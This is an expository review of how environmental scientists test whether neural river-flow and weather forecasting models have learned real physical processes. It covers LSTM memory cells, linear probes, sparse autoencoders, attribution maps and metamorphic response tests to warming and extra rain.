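# Checking whether a neural forecasting model's learned processes match domain knowledge in environmental science

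## Forecasting models, their internal states and the reasons for checking them

Environmental scientists forecast rivers and weather with two kinds of model. In a process-based model, experts write equations for how water, air and heat move, then tune the constants to fit measurements. In a neural model, a network with hundreds or millions of adjustable numbers learns the relation between inputs and outputs from past records, without being given an equation for snowmelt or a definition of a cyclone. Neural models now match or beat process-based ones on many measures of forecast skill. Scientists have therefore begun to check whether the networks have also learned the processes that experts know, either by examining the numbers inside a network or by observing how its forecasts respond to chosen inputs. Much of this work concerns river flow, and studies of global weather models came later.

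### Stores of water and memory cells

A rainfall-runoff model predicts the flow of a river from the weather and from the properties of its catchment, the area of land whose water drains to one point on the river. Today's weather is only part of what it needs. Snow that fell in December may reach the river in May, and a storm on wet soil produces far more flow than the same storm on dry soil. Hydrologists therefore write process-based models in what they call state-space form, which Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, set out in this way:

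$$s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the weather on day $t$, $s_t$ lists the stores at the end of that day (such as the millimetres of water in the snowpack and in the soil), and $\theta$ is a set of parameters. A second function turns the stores and the weather into river flow. The process knowledge is in the rules that make up $g$. For snow, $g$ might add the day's precipitation to the pack when the air is below freezing, and remove an amount that grows with every degree above freezing. Experts choose the form of these rules, and calibration then adjusts $\theta$ until the simulated flow fits the record from the river gauge. The difficulty, as Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) point out in *NeuralHydrology*, is that much of hydrology happens underground, where detailed measurements are rare. The true stores and parameters are usually unknown.

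The neural network that hydrologists have examined most closely is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries a memory forward from one time step to the next. That memory is a vector of numbers called the cell state, $c_t$. *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings* (2025) gives the standard equations, which in slightly tidied notation are:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
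$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ act as valves, called gates. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each day the forget gate $f_t$ sets what fraction of each memory cell to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $g_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state $h_t$. A final layer turns $h_t$ into a prediction of flow. Training sets all the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ by reducing the prediction error.

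The fifth equation caught hydrologists' attention because it can describe a store of water. If a bucket loses a fixed fraction $k$ of its water every day and gains the day's rain $P_t$, its contents follow $S_t = (1-k)S_{t-1} + P_t$. An LSTM cell with a forget gate of $1-k$ and an added term equal to $P_t$ obeys the same equation. A snowpack would need a forget gate close to 1 through the winter and a lower one in the thaw, which the network can produce because its gates respond to the weather. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) gives a practical reason why the LSTM also suits slow stores. Unlike other recurrent networks, it does not suffer from training signals that fade or blow up over long sequences, so it can learn links between inputs and outputs that lie months apart.

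A memory cell in a trained LSTM resembles a store of water, such as a snowpack, in form, but nothing in the equations requires it to represent water. Its contents have no units and can turn negative, and what leaves one cell need not enter another. Lees and colleagues note that the network can also spread information about one process over several cells. They say the main difference from classical models is that those models can represent only the processes somebody coded into them, while an LSTM can infer any process that the data allow and that helps with its training task. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a trained LSTM has inferred the familiar processes, and whether any single cell represents the snowpack.

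The same question arises in a different form for weather models. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a neural model, built at DeepMind, that learns from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations. It forecasts hundreds of variables worldwide for ten days ahead, on a quarter-degree grid, in under a minute. It beat the most accurate operational deterministic systems on 90% of 1,380 targets. According to *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025), GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters and was trained on 40 years of the ERA5 reanalysis. It covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points, each with a vector of numbers that 16 layers update in turn. It has no memory cell that persists for months. Wind, pressure and temperature are already in its inputs and outputs, so there is little point in searching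 its intermediate vectors for them. It makes more sense to look there for whole weather systems, such as a tropical cyclone, or surface conditions missing from its data.

### A high score from a leaking model

Hydrologists usually judge a rainfall-runoff model by how closely its simulated flow follows the observed flow. The most common score is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\hat{q}_t - q_t)^2}{\sum_t (\bar{q} - q_t)^2}$$

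Here $\hat{q}_t$ is the simulated flow on day $t$, $q_t$ is the observed flow, and $\bar{q}$ is the mean of the observations. Both sums run over every day of the record. The numerator is the sum of the model's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from predicting the mean every day. A perfect simulation scores 1, a model only as accurate as the mean scores 0, and there is no lower limit. The two LSTMs that Kratzert and colleagues trained on American rivers scored 0.76 and 0.72 in years outside the training record, which the team considered reasonably good.

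The formula uses only flows at the gauge, not evaporation, snow or soil water, so a model that loses water can still score well. In *HydroTuring*, a benchmark of physics tests for hydrologic models, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple bucket models to the same daily runoff record. One conserves water, while the other sends 15% of the water it receives to a sink that does not appear in its outputs. The model that conserves water reached an NSE of 0.97 and the leaking one 0.93. A widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good.

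A model can lose so much water and still predict the river's flow correctly because calibration can offset the loss by lowering evaporation. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1,000 mm of rain falls in a year and 400 mm runs off. In a sound model, the other 600 mm must evaporate. A leaking model loses 150 mm to the sink, so calibration can settle on parameters that evaporate only 450 mm, and runoff is still 400 mm. The gauge record determines how much water doesn't reach the river, but not how much of it evaporates. This matters when conditions change. If a hotter climate raised evaporation by a fifth in both models, runoff would fall to 280 mm in the sound model and 310 mm in the leaking one.

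Li and colleagues conclude that a score based on flow cannot distinguish the two models. That seems slightly too strong, since anyone who had both would correctly choose the one that scored 0.97 over the one that scored 0.93. But a forecaster seldom has the sound model for comparison, and someone who sees only the 0.93 cannot tell whether the shortfall comes from bad rain gauges, a crude treatment of the soil or a leak. Adding up the model's rain, evaporation, runoff and change in storage would reveal the leak, but a network that outputs only river flow does not supply those terms.

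Hydrologists had this worry before they used neural networks. Klemeš wrote in 1986 that models "must work well for the right reasons", and James Kirchner titled a 2006 paper *Getting the right answers for the right reasons*. The answer is the flow at the gauge, and the reasons are the model's account of where the water went on the way there. Li and colleagues present their leaking bucket as a case of the right answer for the wrong reason. Kratzert and colleagues quote Klemeš and offer this demand for the right reasons as an explanation of why neural networks had a poor reputation among hydrologists.

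The leaking bucket is also an instance of equifinality, in which many different models fit one record about equally well. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, traces the word to the study of landforms, where different processes and histories can produce similar hills and valleys, so the shape of the land alone may not reveal its causes. His evidence in hydrology came largely from running models many thousands of times with randomly drawn parameters, which produced acceptable fits throughout the parameter space, including far from the best one. He expects this wherever a model has many parameters and the data contain too little information to determine them. Adding realism to a model can worsen the problem, because each new process adds parameters, often without new measurements. The competing models may differ in their explanations of how the catchment works, as well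 as in their parameter values.

A group at the University of Arizona produced similar results but, by Beven's account, kept looking for better ways to find the optimal model. Beven replies that the apparent optimum may move when the calibration period, the errors in the input data or the choice of score changes, so picking it means discarding many models that are very nearly as good. He allows that a catchment's overall response to rain is sometimes simple and easy to identify. In that case, the rival models reproduce the same behaviour in different ways, and the ambiguity is only in how they describe the river.

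Neural networks can, if anything, fit the same data in more ways than the models Beven had in mind. Kratzert and colleagues used LSTMs with only ten memory cells and five weather variables as input, and fitted them to about 15 years of daily flow at a single gauge. By the equations above, each LSTM still has 4 × (50 + 100 + 10) = 640 weights in its gates and candidate term, plus 11 in the output layer. Training it again from a different random start would usually give different weights and a similar score. A high NSE therefore doesn't show which of many possible internal arrangements a given network has learned.

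The model's score also doesn't cover most of the conditions the network might meet. In a rough calculation, Li and colleagues describe the state of a catchment by six quantities (precipitation, temperature, evaporative demand, and the water in soil, snow and groundwater) and divide each into ten bands, which gives a million combinations. A record of 40 years has 14,610 days, so it can include at most 1.5% of them. Many of the combinations could never occur, such as deep snow in a heatwave, so the record covers a larger share of the possible ones. But one day is usually much like the day before, so the record contains far fewer than 14,610 separate combinations. A model forecasting in a warmer climate or during a record storm will still be working partly outside the conditions it was scored on.

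This is the main reason scientists give for looking beyond the score. Kratzert and colleagues want reasons to trust a model when it has to extrapolate, ways to diagnose its mistakes and, possibly, findings that hydrologists could use elsewhere. MacMillan and Ouellette ask whether weather models encode physical laws at all and, relatedly, whether they work beyond their training data. Progress has been slow. In July 2026, *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* still described what neural networks learn internally about catchments as only partly interpretable in physical terms.

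### Ways of checking

Input attribution traces a number that the network produces back to the inputs that moved it. Kratzert and colleagues used a version called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline input $x'$ and moves towards the real input $x$ in $m$ small steps. At each step it records how steeply the number of interest, $F$, changes with input $i$. It then averages those slopes and multiplies by the total change in the input:

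$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

$F$ can be the forecast flow or the value of a single memory cell. The result is a score for each weather variable on each of the 365 days of input. The scores depend on the baseline. Kratzert and colleagues used a baseline of zeros, which represents a year of constant average weather because they had centred each variable on its training mean.

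A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to estimate a known quantity from a network's internal state. Lees and colleagues ran a trained LSTM, saved its cell state $c_t$ for each day, and fitted weights $\beta$ and a constant $b$ so that $\beta \cdot c_t + b$ matched as closely as possible the soil moisture or snow depth in ERA5-Land, a reanalysis of land conditions. The LSTM had received neither quantity during training. Lees and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can probe only for quantities that already have a data series, because the probe needs a target to fit. That series may itself come from a model, as the ERA5-Land data do.

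Sparse autoencoders do without a target. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a few active patterns out of many. For the vector $v$ at one point of GraphCast's mesh, MacMillan and Ouellette write

$$v \approx W\alpha + b,$$

where at most $k$ entries of $\alpha$ differ from zero. In one of their autoencoders the dictionary $W$ held 4,096 patterns and $k$ was 32. Each pattern is a feature, a direction in the model's internal activity, and a scientist has to work out what it stands for by looking at where and when it is active. An intervention can then test the guess. MacMillan and Ouellette multiply one feature's activity by $1+\gamma$ while the model runs, restore the part of $v$ that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, and let the forecast continue. A positive $\gamma$ strengthens the feature. Setting $\gamma = -1$ removes it,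 which is called ablation.

A response test checks a model using only its inputs and outputs. The experimenter runs the model twice, changes one input between the runs while holding the rest fixed, and compares the change in output with what physics requires. For example, warmer air with the same rain must lower the runoff. Li and colleagues call their tests "physics probes", but these are unrelated to the linear probes of Lees and colleagues. A response test works even on a model whose weights are secret, but it does not show how the model produced the response.

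### Four claims about a learned process

These checks bear on different claims, which people often run together when they write that a network "has learned" snow or soil moisture. With snow as the example, the claims are:

1. The quantity can be read from the model. Someone with access to the cell state can calculate roughly how much snow lies in the catchment.
2. The model uses the quantity. If the part of the cell state that represents snow changes, the forecast of river flow changes because of it.
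3. The model uses the quantity correctly. A deeper snowpack leads to more meltwater, in about the right amount and at about the right time of year.
4. The model will go on using it correctly in new conditions, such as a winter warmer than any in the training record.

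## The view that internal agreement with known processes is evidence of learning

A rainfall-runoff LSTM is trained only to predict river flow and receives no data on snow depth. A researcher who finds a quantity inside it that rises and falls with the snowpack might naturally conclude that the model learned to track stored snow because good forecasts depend on it. The researcher might then expect the model to keep tracking snow correctly in unusual weather.

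Kratzert and colleagues suggest that the match between memory cells and physical stores can legitimise using LSTMs in environmental science. They expect this match to be especially useful in novel situations, when a forecaster could inspect the cells and reason about what the model is likely to do. *Understanding the Physics Representation of Deep Learning Models in Environmental Applications* (2023), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, cites climate change as the reason this matters. It aims to identify models whose correct predictions come from correct physics.

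### Hidden nodes on the River Test

The idea is older than hydrologists' use of LSTMs. In *Detection of conceptual model rainfall—runoff processes inside an artificial neural network*, Wilby, Abrahart and Dawson (2003) used a very small network for the River Test in southern England, with seven inputs and three hidden nodes (the units between a network's inputs and its output). They trained it on daily flows that a simple process-based model had simulated from observed rain and evaporation, rather than on the river's measured flow.

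To see what one node contributed, they deleted the other two and recorded the network's output. They compared that output with the process-based model's internal series, such as soil moisture, percolation and groundwater recharge. Different nodes matched quick flow, the fast response to a storm, and baseflow, the slow supply from groundwater. They also found a match with a threshold in the model's soil moisture calculation, which Lees and colleagues later described as soil saturation.

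Wilby and colleagues used simulated flow, which weakens their experiment as evidence about real rivers. But the stores that generated the flow were also simulated, so their values were known exactly, whereas later studies had no known right answer to check against. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a network fitted only to inputs and flow can develop parts that resemble the hidden stores.

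Whether this happens with a real river is less clear. In *Neural Network River Flow Forecasting* (2005), See, Shamseldin and Abrahart repeated the exercise with observed flows from the River Brosna in Ireland. Their network also had three hidden nodes. One gave a good straight-line approximation to the observed flow, and the other two added corrections that differed between the lower and upper levels of a flood. They concluded that the network had replicated different hydrological processes in different periods of a flood. That seems generous, since a straight line with two corrections is roughly what one would expect from any small network fitted to any curve.

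Jain and Kumar (2009), in *Dissection of trained neural network hydrologic models for knowledge extraction*, used data from three contrasting catchments at two time scales. They found that the hidden nodes corresponded to certain subprocesses of the catchment, but that the time scale of the data affected both the best network size and the knowledge they could extract. This makes it harder to interpret the nodes literally as catchment processes, because averaging the record over longer steps does not change those processes. A reasonable reply is that the network does not need a separate quick-flow node once the steps are longer than a flood.

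Two of the River Test study's three authors later came to think that this kind of work was incomplete. In *Legitimising data-driven models*, Mount, Dawson and Abrahart (2013) wrote that the hidden-node studies gave useful insights into the parts of a network but did not fully analyse how the whole network responds to its inputs, or whether that response is legitimate. They still examined how models worked internally, and in two river-forecasting examples they found that complex models with the best scores could have less legitimate mechanisms than simpler models that scored only slightly worse.

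Mount and colleagues also separated two standards that earlier papers tended to merge. A model has mechanistic legitimacy if its response to its inputs is mathematically sensible, for instance if it doesn't jump abruptly between neighbouring values. It has physical legitimacy if its structure corresponds to real processes in the catchment. Abrupt jumps are a sign of overfitting even when nobody knows the right physics, but their absence doesn't show that the model's physics is right.

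### A memory cell that follows the snow

LSTMs offered better evidence for this view because a memory cell can behave like a store of water, which a hidden node without memory cannot do. Kratzert's group first noticed such a cell in 2018 by looking at plots. In a snowy catchment, the cell's value began to rise when temperatures fell below freezing and dropped quickly once even the daily minimum was above freezing.

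Kratzert and colleagues made the comparison more systematic in a 2019 study. They trained one network on the Clearwater River, where 56% of precipitation falls in freezing temperatures, and another on the Little River in California, which gets no snow. Their dataset had no measurements of snow or soil water, so they used the snowpack, upper soil and lower zone (groundwater) stores from an established process-based model that others had already calibrated for these rivers. They called this substitute "far from optimal" but thought the trends would be right. In both basins, several of the ten memory cells had an average correlation above 0.5 with the soil and groundwater stores, and in the Clearwater some cells also tracked the snow.

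They then took the cell that best matched the snowpack and used integrated gradients to find which inputs had changed its value during one year. Precipitation raised it and solar radiation lowered it, but both mattered only when the temperature was near or below freezing. This adds considerable evidence beyond the correlation, because a cell that merely followed the calendar would also peak in late winter but would not be expected to rise with snowfall and fall with sunshine.

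The same method showed how far back the weather still affected each day's forecast. On the Clearwater, this period was less than 10 to 20 days in summer. It grew through the winter and stayed at 140 to 150 days during the melt, going back to about when snow had begun to settle. On the Little River, the period also grew through the wet season, to about 120 days, so a long period is not in itself a sign of snow. The Clearwater differs in its plateau during the melt and its sharp fall once the snow had gone.

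Some of the correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because snow, soil water and groundwater all rise and fall once a year, and any two series that do so will correlate if they peak at about the same time. With ten cells and three stores to compare, a few correlations above 0.5 would not be surprising even in a network without anything like a snowpack. Kratzert and colleagues also could not explain why the memory cells matched the groundwater store better on the Little River, where baseflow makes up about 44% of the flow, than on the Clearwater, where it makes up 66%.

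### One probe for 669 British catchments

Two rivers are a small sample, and a network may spread a process across several memory cells. Lees and colleagues addressed both problems. They trained a single LSTM on 669 catchments in Great Britain, using daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (PET, the water that would evaporate and transpire if supply were unlimited), along with 21 fixed attributes of each catchment, such as soil texture and land cover. The network had 64 memory cells and was trained only to predict river flow.

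They then fitted linear probes to the whole cell state, one for each quantity they were looking for. The method, known as the elastic net, chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert C\beta - y\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\rho\lVert\beta\rVert_1 + \frac{\alpha(1-\rho)}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2$$

Each row of $C$ is the cell state for one catchment on one day, $y$ holds the soil moisture or snow depth for the same catchments and days, and $n$ is the number of rows. The first term is the squared error. The second sums the absolute values of the weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful cells to zero. The third sums their squares, which pulls the weights of similar cells towards each other, so that the probe averages those cells instead of using an arbitrary one. Lees and colleagues set $\alpha$, the overall strength of the penalty, to 1.0 and $\rho$, the share of it given to the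 absolute values, to 0.15.

Using the same $\beta$ for every catchment was important because it tests whether the network represents wet soil in the same way everywhere, although a separate probe for each would have fitted better. The same 64 weights and one constant must work for both the Scottish Highlands and East Anglia.

The targets came from ERA5-Land, which divides the soil into four layers. The table gives the median correlation across the catchments, its square, and the results of two control experiments.

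| Target | Median correlation | Squared | Rerun beside the controls | State from another catchment | State shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil, 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 72% | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Soil, 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 81% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Soil, 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 79% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Soil, 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 59% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Snow, 33 catchments | 0.84 | 71% | – | – | – |

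The paper interprets the snow correlation of 0.84 as meaning that the probe describes 84% of the variance in snow depth. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is about 71%, as the squared column shows. The abstract also reports $R^2$ values above 0.8, but among these medians only the one for soil between 7 and 28 cm is that high when squared. Even the squared values somewhat overstate the probe's accuracy, since a correlation ignores errors in the average level and in the size of the fluctuations.

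Lees and colleagues label the soil medians as results for the training period, but this is probably not a serious problem, because a probe with 65 parameters has little room to memorise years of data from 669 catchments. They also report similar findings when they trained the LSTM from different random starts. This is important for their case because, if networks with different weights all contain a readable soil signal, the signal is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

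When the team fitted a snow probe to all 669 catchments, the penalty drove every weight to zero. Only 33 of the catchments receive more than 5% of their precipitation as snow, so for the rest the target is almost always flat, and large weights add more to the penalty than they remove from the error. When the team restricted the probe to those 33, its output stayed nearly constant in summer and peaked in winter, as it should. Even on its own, one of the two cells with the largest weights looked like a snow record. The network was the same in both cases, so a probe can miss a quantity that the network does represent if the researcher doesn't already know where to look.

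#### What the controls rule out

A probe can also succeed by combining signals that have nothing to do with the quantity it is meant to detect. Lees and colleagues took this concern from Hewitt and Liang, who had studied probes of language models, and ran two controls to test for it. In the spatial control, the probe had to predict one catchment's soil moisture from another's cell state. In the other, they shifted the data by 180 days so that the state and the target came from different seasons.

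Both changes lowered the correlations, which the team takes as strong evidence that the signal is specific to the place and the day. The evidence that it is specific to the place is weaker than they suggest. The cell state of the wrong catchment still gave a correlation of 0.76 for soil moisture between 7 and 28 cm deep, or 58% of the variance, compared with 81% for the right catchment. Much of what the probe reads is therefore how wet Britain is overall at the time. Lees and colleagues acknowledge that soil moisture is highly correlated across the country, and that neighbouring catchments can even share one cell of the ERA5-Land grid.

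The 180-day shift lowered the correlations more, though the two deepest layers still had correlations of 0.63 and 0.50. One possible reason is that shifting a seasonal cycle by half a year inverts it, and a linear probe can undo this by reversing the signs of its weights. If so, those figures show how well a probe can perform using the seasonal cycle alone. That would not explain why the correlation for the layer between 7 and 28 cm fell to 0.26.

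A more informative comparison would be with a much simpler summary of past weather, such as a running total of rain minus evaporation, or the state of an untrained LSTM with random weights. ERA5-Land calculates soil moisture by feeding reconstructed weather into a land model, without using soil moisture measurements. Both quantities the probe compares therefore derive from past weather, and almost anything that accumulates rain and slowly loses it would correlate with the target to some degree. Neither existing control shows how close to 0.90 such a simple accumulator would come. Without that measurement, it is hard to say how much of the match is due to what the LSTM learned from the river.

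#### A second soil record and the missing level

As a check on ERA5-Land, Lees and colleagues fitted another probe to a European Space Agency satellite product that estimates moisture in the top 5 to 10 cm of soil. The median correlation fell to 0.64. The median correlation between the satellite product and the top layer of ERA5-Land is only 0.50, so the lower score may reflect the data more than the network. "Agreement with known soil moisture" also means agreement with one uncertain estimate of it, because nobody has directly measured the average soil moisture of a whole catchment.

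The probe tracked the rise and fall of soil moisture in each catchment but not its average level, an error that the correlations do not reflect. Even in a catchment with dry soil, its predictions stayed near the British average. The 60 catchments with the largest errors of this kind were mostly much wetter or much drier than average. The error arises because the linear probe has a single constant for all catchments instead of a separate baseline for each.

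When Lees and colleagues added each river gauge's identity to the probe's inputs, most of the error disappeared. This was inevitable, because the probe could then store each catchment's average itself. A small non-linear probe, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, also recovered much of the soil moisture level without the gauge's identity as an input. Lees and colleagues infer that the LSTM contains the information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. They may be right, but the LSTM also receives the climate and soil type of every catchment as inputs, and a flexible probe could use traces of these to identify a dry catchment and supply a typical value. They note that a more complex probe is more likely to give a false positive. The level matters for forecasting because the flow after a storm depends on how full the soil is, which cannot be determined just from knowing that the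 soil is wetter than usual for that place.

### Later matches, in rivers and in weather

Researchers still use this kind of comparison. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) examined two versions of a network with a fast store and a slow store in a watershed dominated by snow. The stores had correlations of up to 0.8 with satellite soil moisture. In one version, the fast store followed the surface soil more closely and the slow store followed the root zone, as a hydrologist would hope. The division was less clear in the other version. Both versions had lower correlations with snow, which is disappointing given its importance in this watershed.

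For weather models, the nearest equivalent to the British study is by Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes*. They left Microsoft's Aurora, a weather model with 1.3 billion parameters, unchanged and trained small networks to estimate quantities from its internal state that were not part of its original training. On data from 2020, the correlation was 0.969 for soil moisture and 0.958 for potential evaporation, but only 0.420 for runoff. The estimates were better for quantities with a close physical connection to the weather variables Aurora already handled. Lehmann and colleagues take this as a sign that Aurora's internal state captures meaningful physical relationships.

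These figures look better than the British ones, but they measure something else. Lees and colleagues correlated two series over time within each catchment. Lehmann and colleagues correlated two maps of the world, so their score partly reflects the difference between dry deserts and wet rainforests. A fixed map of average soil moisture would score well, and Aurora receives soil type as an input. Their decoders are also far more flexible than a linear probe, with about 300,000 parameters each. Runoff scored low, and retraining the whole of Aurora on the new variables raised its score only to 0.559, so the difficulty cannot lie entirely in the decoder.

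*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) avoids training a separate decoder for every quantity. It passes vectors from an intermediate layer of a weather model through the model's own final stage, which turns them into physical quantities. If the layers use different coordinates, a linear map plus a constant first converts one set into the other. The translated vectors showed a consistent structure through the model, which suggests that researchers can follow a forecast in physical terms as the network builds it.

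### From a match to reliability

All of these studies show that someone with access to a network can read familiar quantities from it. The view in this section needs more than that, because a forecaster wants to know what the network will do next winter. Put together from what Lees and colleagues and Kratzert and colleagues wrote, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An LSTM trained only to predict river flow contains soil moisture and snow, in a form that one linear formula can read across many catchments.
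2. Training put them there because they help to predict flow.
3. A single shared process is a simpler way to predict flow in hundreds of catchments than hundreds of separate coincidences, and neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution to a task.
4. **So** the network predicts flow by means of the real process, and will go on doing so in places and weather that it has not met.

The probe directly supports the opening claim, with the reservations above about levels and simpler accumulators of rain, but it does not directly support the claim about why the information is there. Lees and colleagues argue that training adjusts the cell state only to reduce errors in flow, so its contents must be useful. But a memory that records rain for any purpose will contain something close to soil moisture as a by-product, whether or not the final layer uses it in that form. Finding out whether it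 does requires an intervention, like those of MacMillan and Ouellette on GraphCast.

The view rests mainly on the appeal to simplicity, which is a better argument than it may sound. By the LSTM equations given earlier, a network with 64 cells and 24 inputs has 22,784 weights in its gates and candidate term, plus 65 in the output layer. That is about 34 for each of the 669 catchments. Thirty-four weights might be enough for a crude rule, but the network cannot reserve a separate group of weights for each river, because every weight affects every catchment. A rule that works everywhere is therefore much easier to learn than 669 exceptions. The success of a single probe is consistent with the network having learned such a rule.

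Some evidence also suggests that the shared rule could be short. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* cites earlier results in which models with only one or two stores, plus units designed for snow, were nearly as accurate as LSTMs trained on individual basins. If one or two stores are nearly enough to describe a catchment, a network that predicts its flow well has probably learned something equivalent to them.

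Lees and colleagues add that LSTMs also predict well in catchments absent from their training data. Separate coincidences would not be expected to carry over to a new river, so this is evidence for a shared rule.

The weakness in choosing between one real process and hundreds of coincidences is that it leaves out a single coincidence that holds everywhere. Summer brings higher temperatures, stronger sunshine and more evaporation together in every British catchment. A network could use temperature as a substitute for the other two. That simple rule would hold in all 669 catchments and in a British catchment outside the training set, and the soil signal in the network's memory would also look right. The rule would fail only when the usual relation between temperature and evaporation changed, as it might in a warmer climate. Adding more British catchments to the training set would not expose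 the problem, because they all share the same seasons.

So the simplicity argument is fairly convincing for new places with a familiar climate, but much less so for a new climate. Lees and colleagues say only that physically realistic mappings offer "a potential explanation" of why LSTMs do well outside their training data, and they do not test a changed climate. Other researchers have since run experiments with artificially warmed inputs, which give far more direct evidence about the final step than any probe can.

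### Attribution maps and the case for mechanisms

Climate scientists have also mapped which inputs matter to a network. In *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) trained a small network to tell El Niño from La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a natural cycle in the tropical Pacific, using global maps of sea-surface temperature. It classified all 168 test months correctly, compared with 81.5% for linear regression. They traced each decision back to the input map using layerwise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among its inputs one layer at a time. The relevant areas were mainly in the tropical Pacific, and they moved between its centre and east depending on the type of El Niño.

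The match is close, but the task made that likely because the correct labels came from an index that averages temperatures in one part of the tropical Pacific. The network could hardly have succeeded by relying on data from anywhere else. Toms and colleagues deliberately chose an easy case to test whether the method would recover something already known before anyone used it to look for something new.

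By 2026 some supporters of examining models' internals considered such maps insufficient. Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the view in *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, a white paper for the US National Academies' ten-year plan for Earth science from space. They argue that forecast skill and physical reliability are distinct, and that existing benchmarks measure only skill. They give the example of a model that predicts ground-level ozone from its usual correlation with temperature, which can score well for years and then fail when emissions or wildfire smoke alter that correlation.

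Attribution maps might not reveal that a model has learned the wrong process. Kelp and colleagues call the existing methods largely correlational, because a forecast can depend on the correct inputs even if the calculation that follows is unrelated to the physics. They want researchers to identify the features inside a model and the pathways that connect them, and then to test those features by intervention. They argue that such a description would be closer to the equations of a process-based model, which let scientists trace an error to a particular assumption. It would therefore be "particularly suited to anticipating a model's behavior outside its training distribution". They propose a research programme on the safety of these models, partly so that scientists can foresee the conditions in which a model will fail before anyone relies on it.

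This position is more demanding than the one hydrologists took in 2019 and 2022, because a correlation between a memory cell and the snowpack would no longer be enough. It also fits the reason people trust process-based models. Someone who knows that a model calculates snowmelt in proportion to the degrees above freezing can predict what it will do in a winter five degrees warmer, and where that rule is likely to fail. Researchers could do the same with a neural network if they could recover a similarly clear rule from it.

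So far, this is more a hope than a finding. The white paper gives no example of a researcher who examined a network's internals, predicted how it would fail in new conditions and then saw it fail that way. The most striking failure it describes is in a version of Aurora that others had retrained for air pollution. The model forecasts individual pollutants skilfully up to five days ahead, but it does not preserve the chemical relationship between nitrogen oxides and ozone in sunlight. This failure is visible in the model's output concentrations, which are negative in some areas.

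## The view that a model should be judged by its responses to controlled changes

Anyone who plotted Aurora's air-pollution forecasts could see the negative concentrations without knowing how the network had produced them. Some scientists think most checking should likewise rely on a model's outputs. Hydrologists may not know how much water a catchment's soil holds, but they know that more rain should not mean less runoff, and that hotter air with the same rain should leave less water for the river. They can make those changes to a model's input and see how its forecast changes. On this view, a model is usable if it responds correctly, whether or not its memory resembles a snowpack. Being able to read soil moisture perfectly from its cell state would not make it safe if it responded wrongly.

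The argument for judging a model by its responses to controlled changes is strongest where probes provide little evidence. An experimenter can test whether a network uses temperature as a substitute for evaporative demand by raising the input temperature and leaving the other inputs unchanged. More British data would not expose this substitution.

Anyone who can run a network can also use a response test to see how it behaves in a hotter climate, by giving it hotter weather as input. They don't need to work out the network's mechanism first and predict its behavior from that, which is what Kelp and colleagues hope to do.

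### Ten per cent more rain, one degree more heat

The fullest statement of the argument comes from Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*. They start from the difficulty that a forecast for a changed climate has no observations to check it against. Metamorphic testing gets round this by choosing changes to the input for which experts know at least the direction of the response. If $Q(P, T)$ is the flow that a model simulates from a record of precipitation and temperature, the two changes they chose give

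$$\Delta Q_P = Q(1.1P,\ T) - Q(P,\ T)$$
$$\Delta Q_T = Q(P,\ T + 1\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}) - Q(P,\ T)$$

More rain should raise the flow, mainly during storms. In a warm catchment, a degree of warming should lower the flow, especially in summer, because more water evaporates. In a snowy catchment, warming should first raise the flow because more precipitation falls as rain and the snow melts earlier. It should then lower the flow because the melt finishes sooner. Reichert and colleagues allow for small exceptions, such as when extra rain creates a larger flood wave, which travels faster, so the peak arrives early and the flow just after it is briefly lower.

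One study compared an LSTM trained on 671 American catchments with two process-based models, using 12 catchments where all three had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency above 0.8 in the calibration years. All three responded to changes in rainfall as expected. In the warm lowland catchments, however, one degree of warming often raised the flow predicted by the LSTM, especially during floods. The same warming lowered the flow predicted by the process-based models, apart from brief shifts in the timing of peaks.

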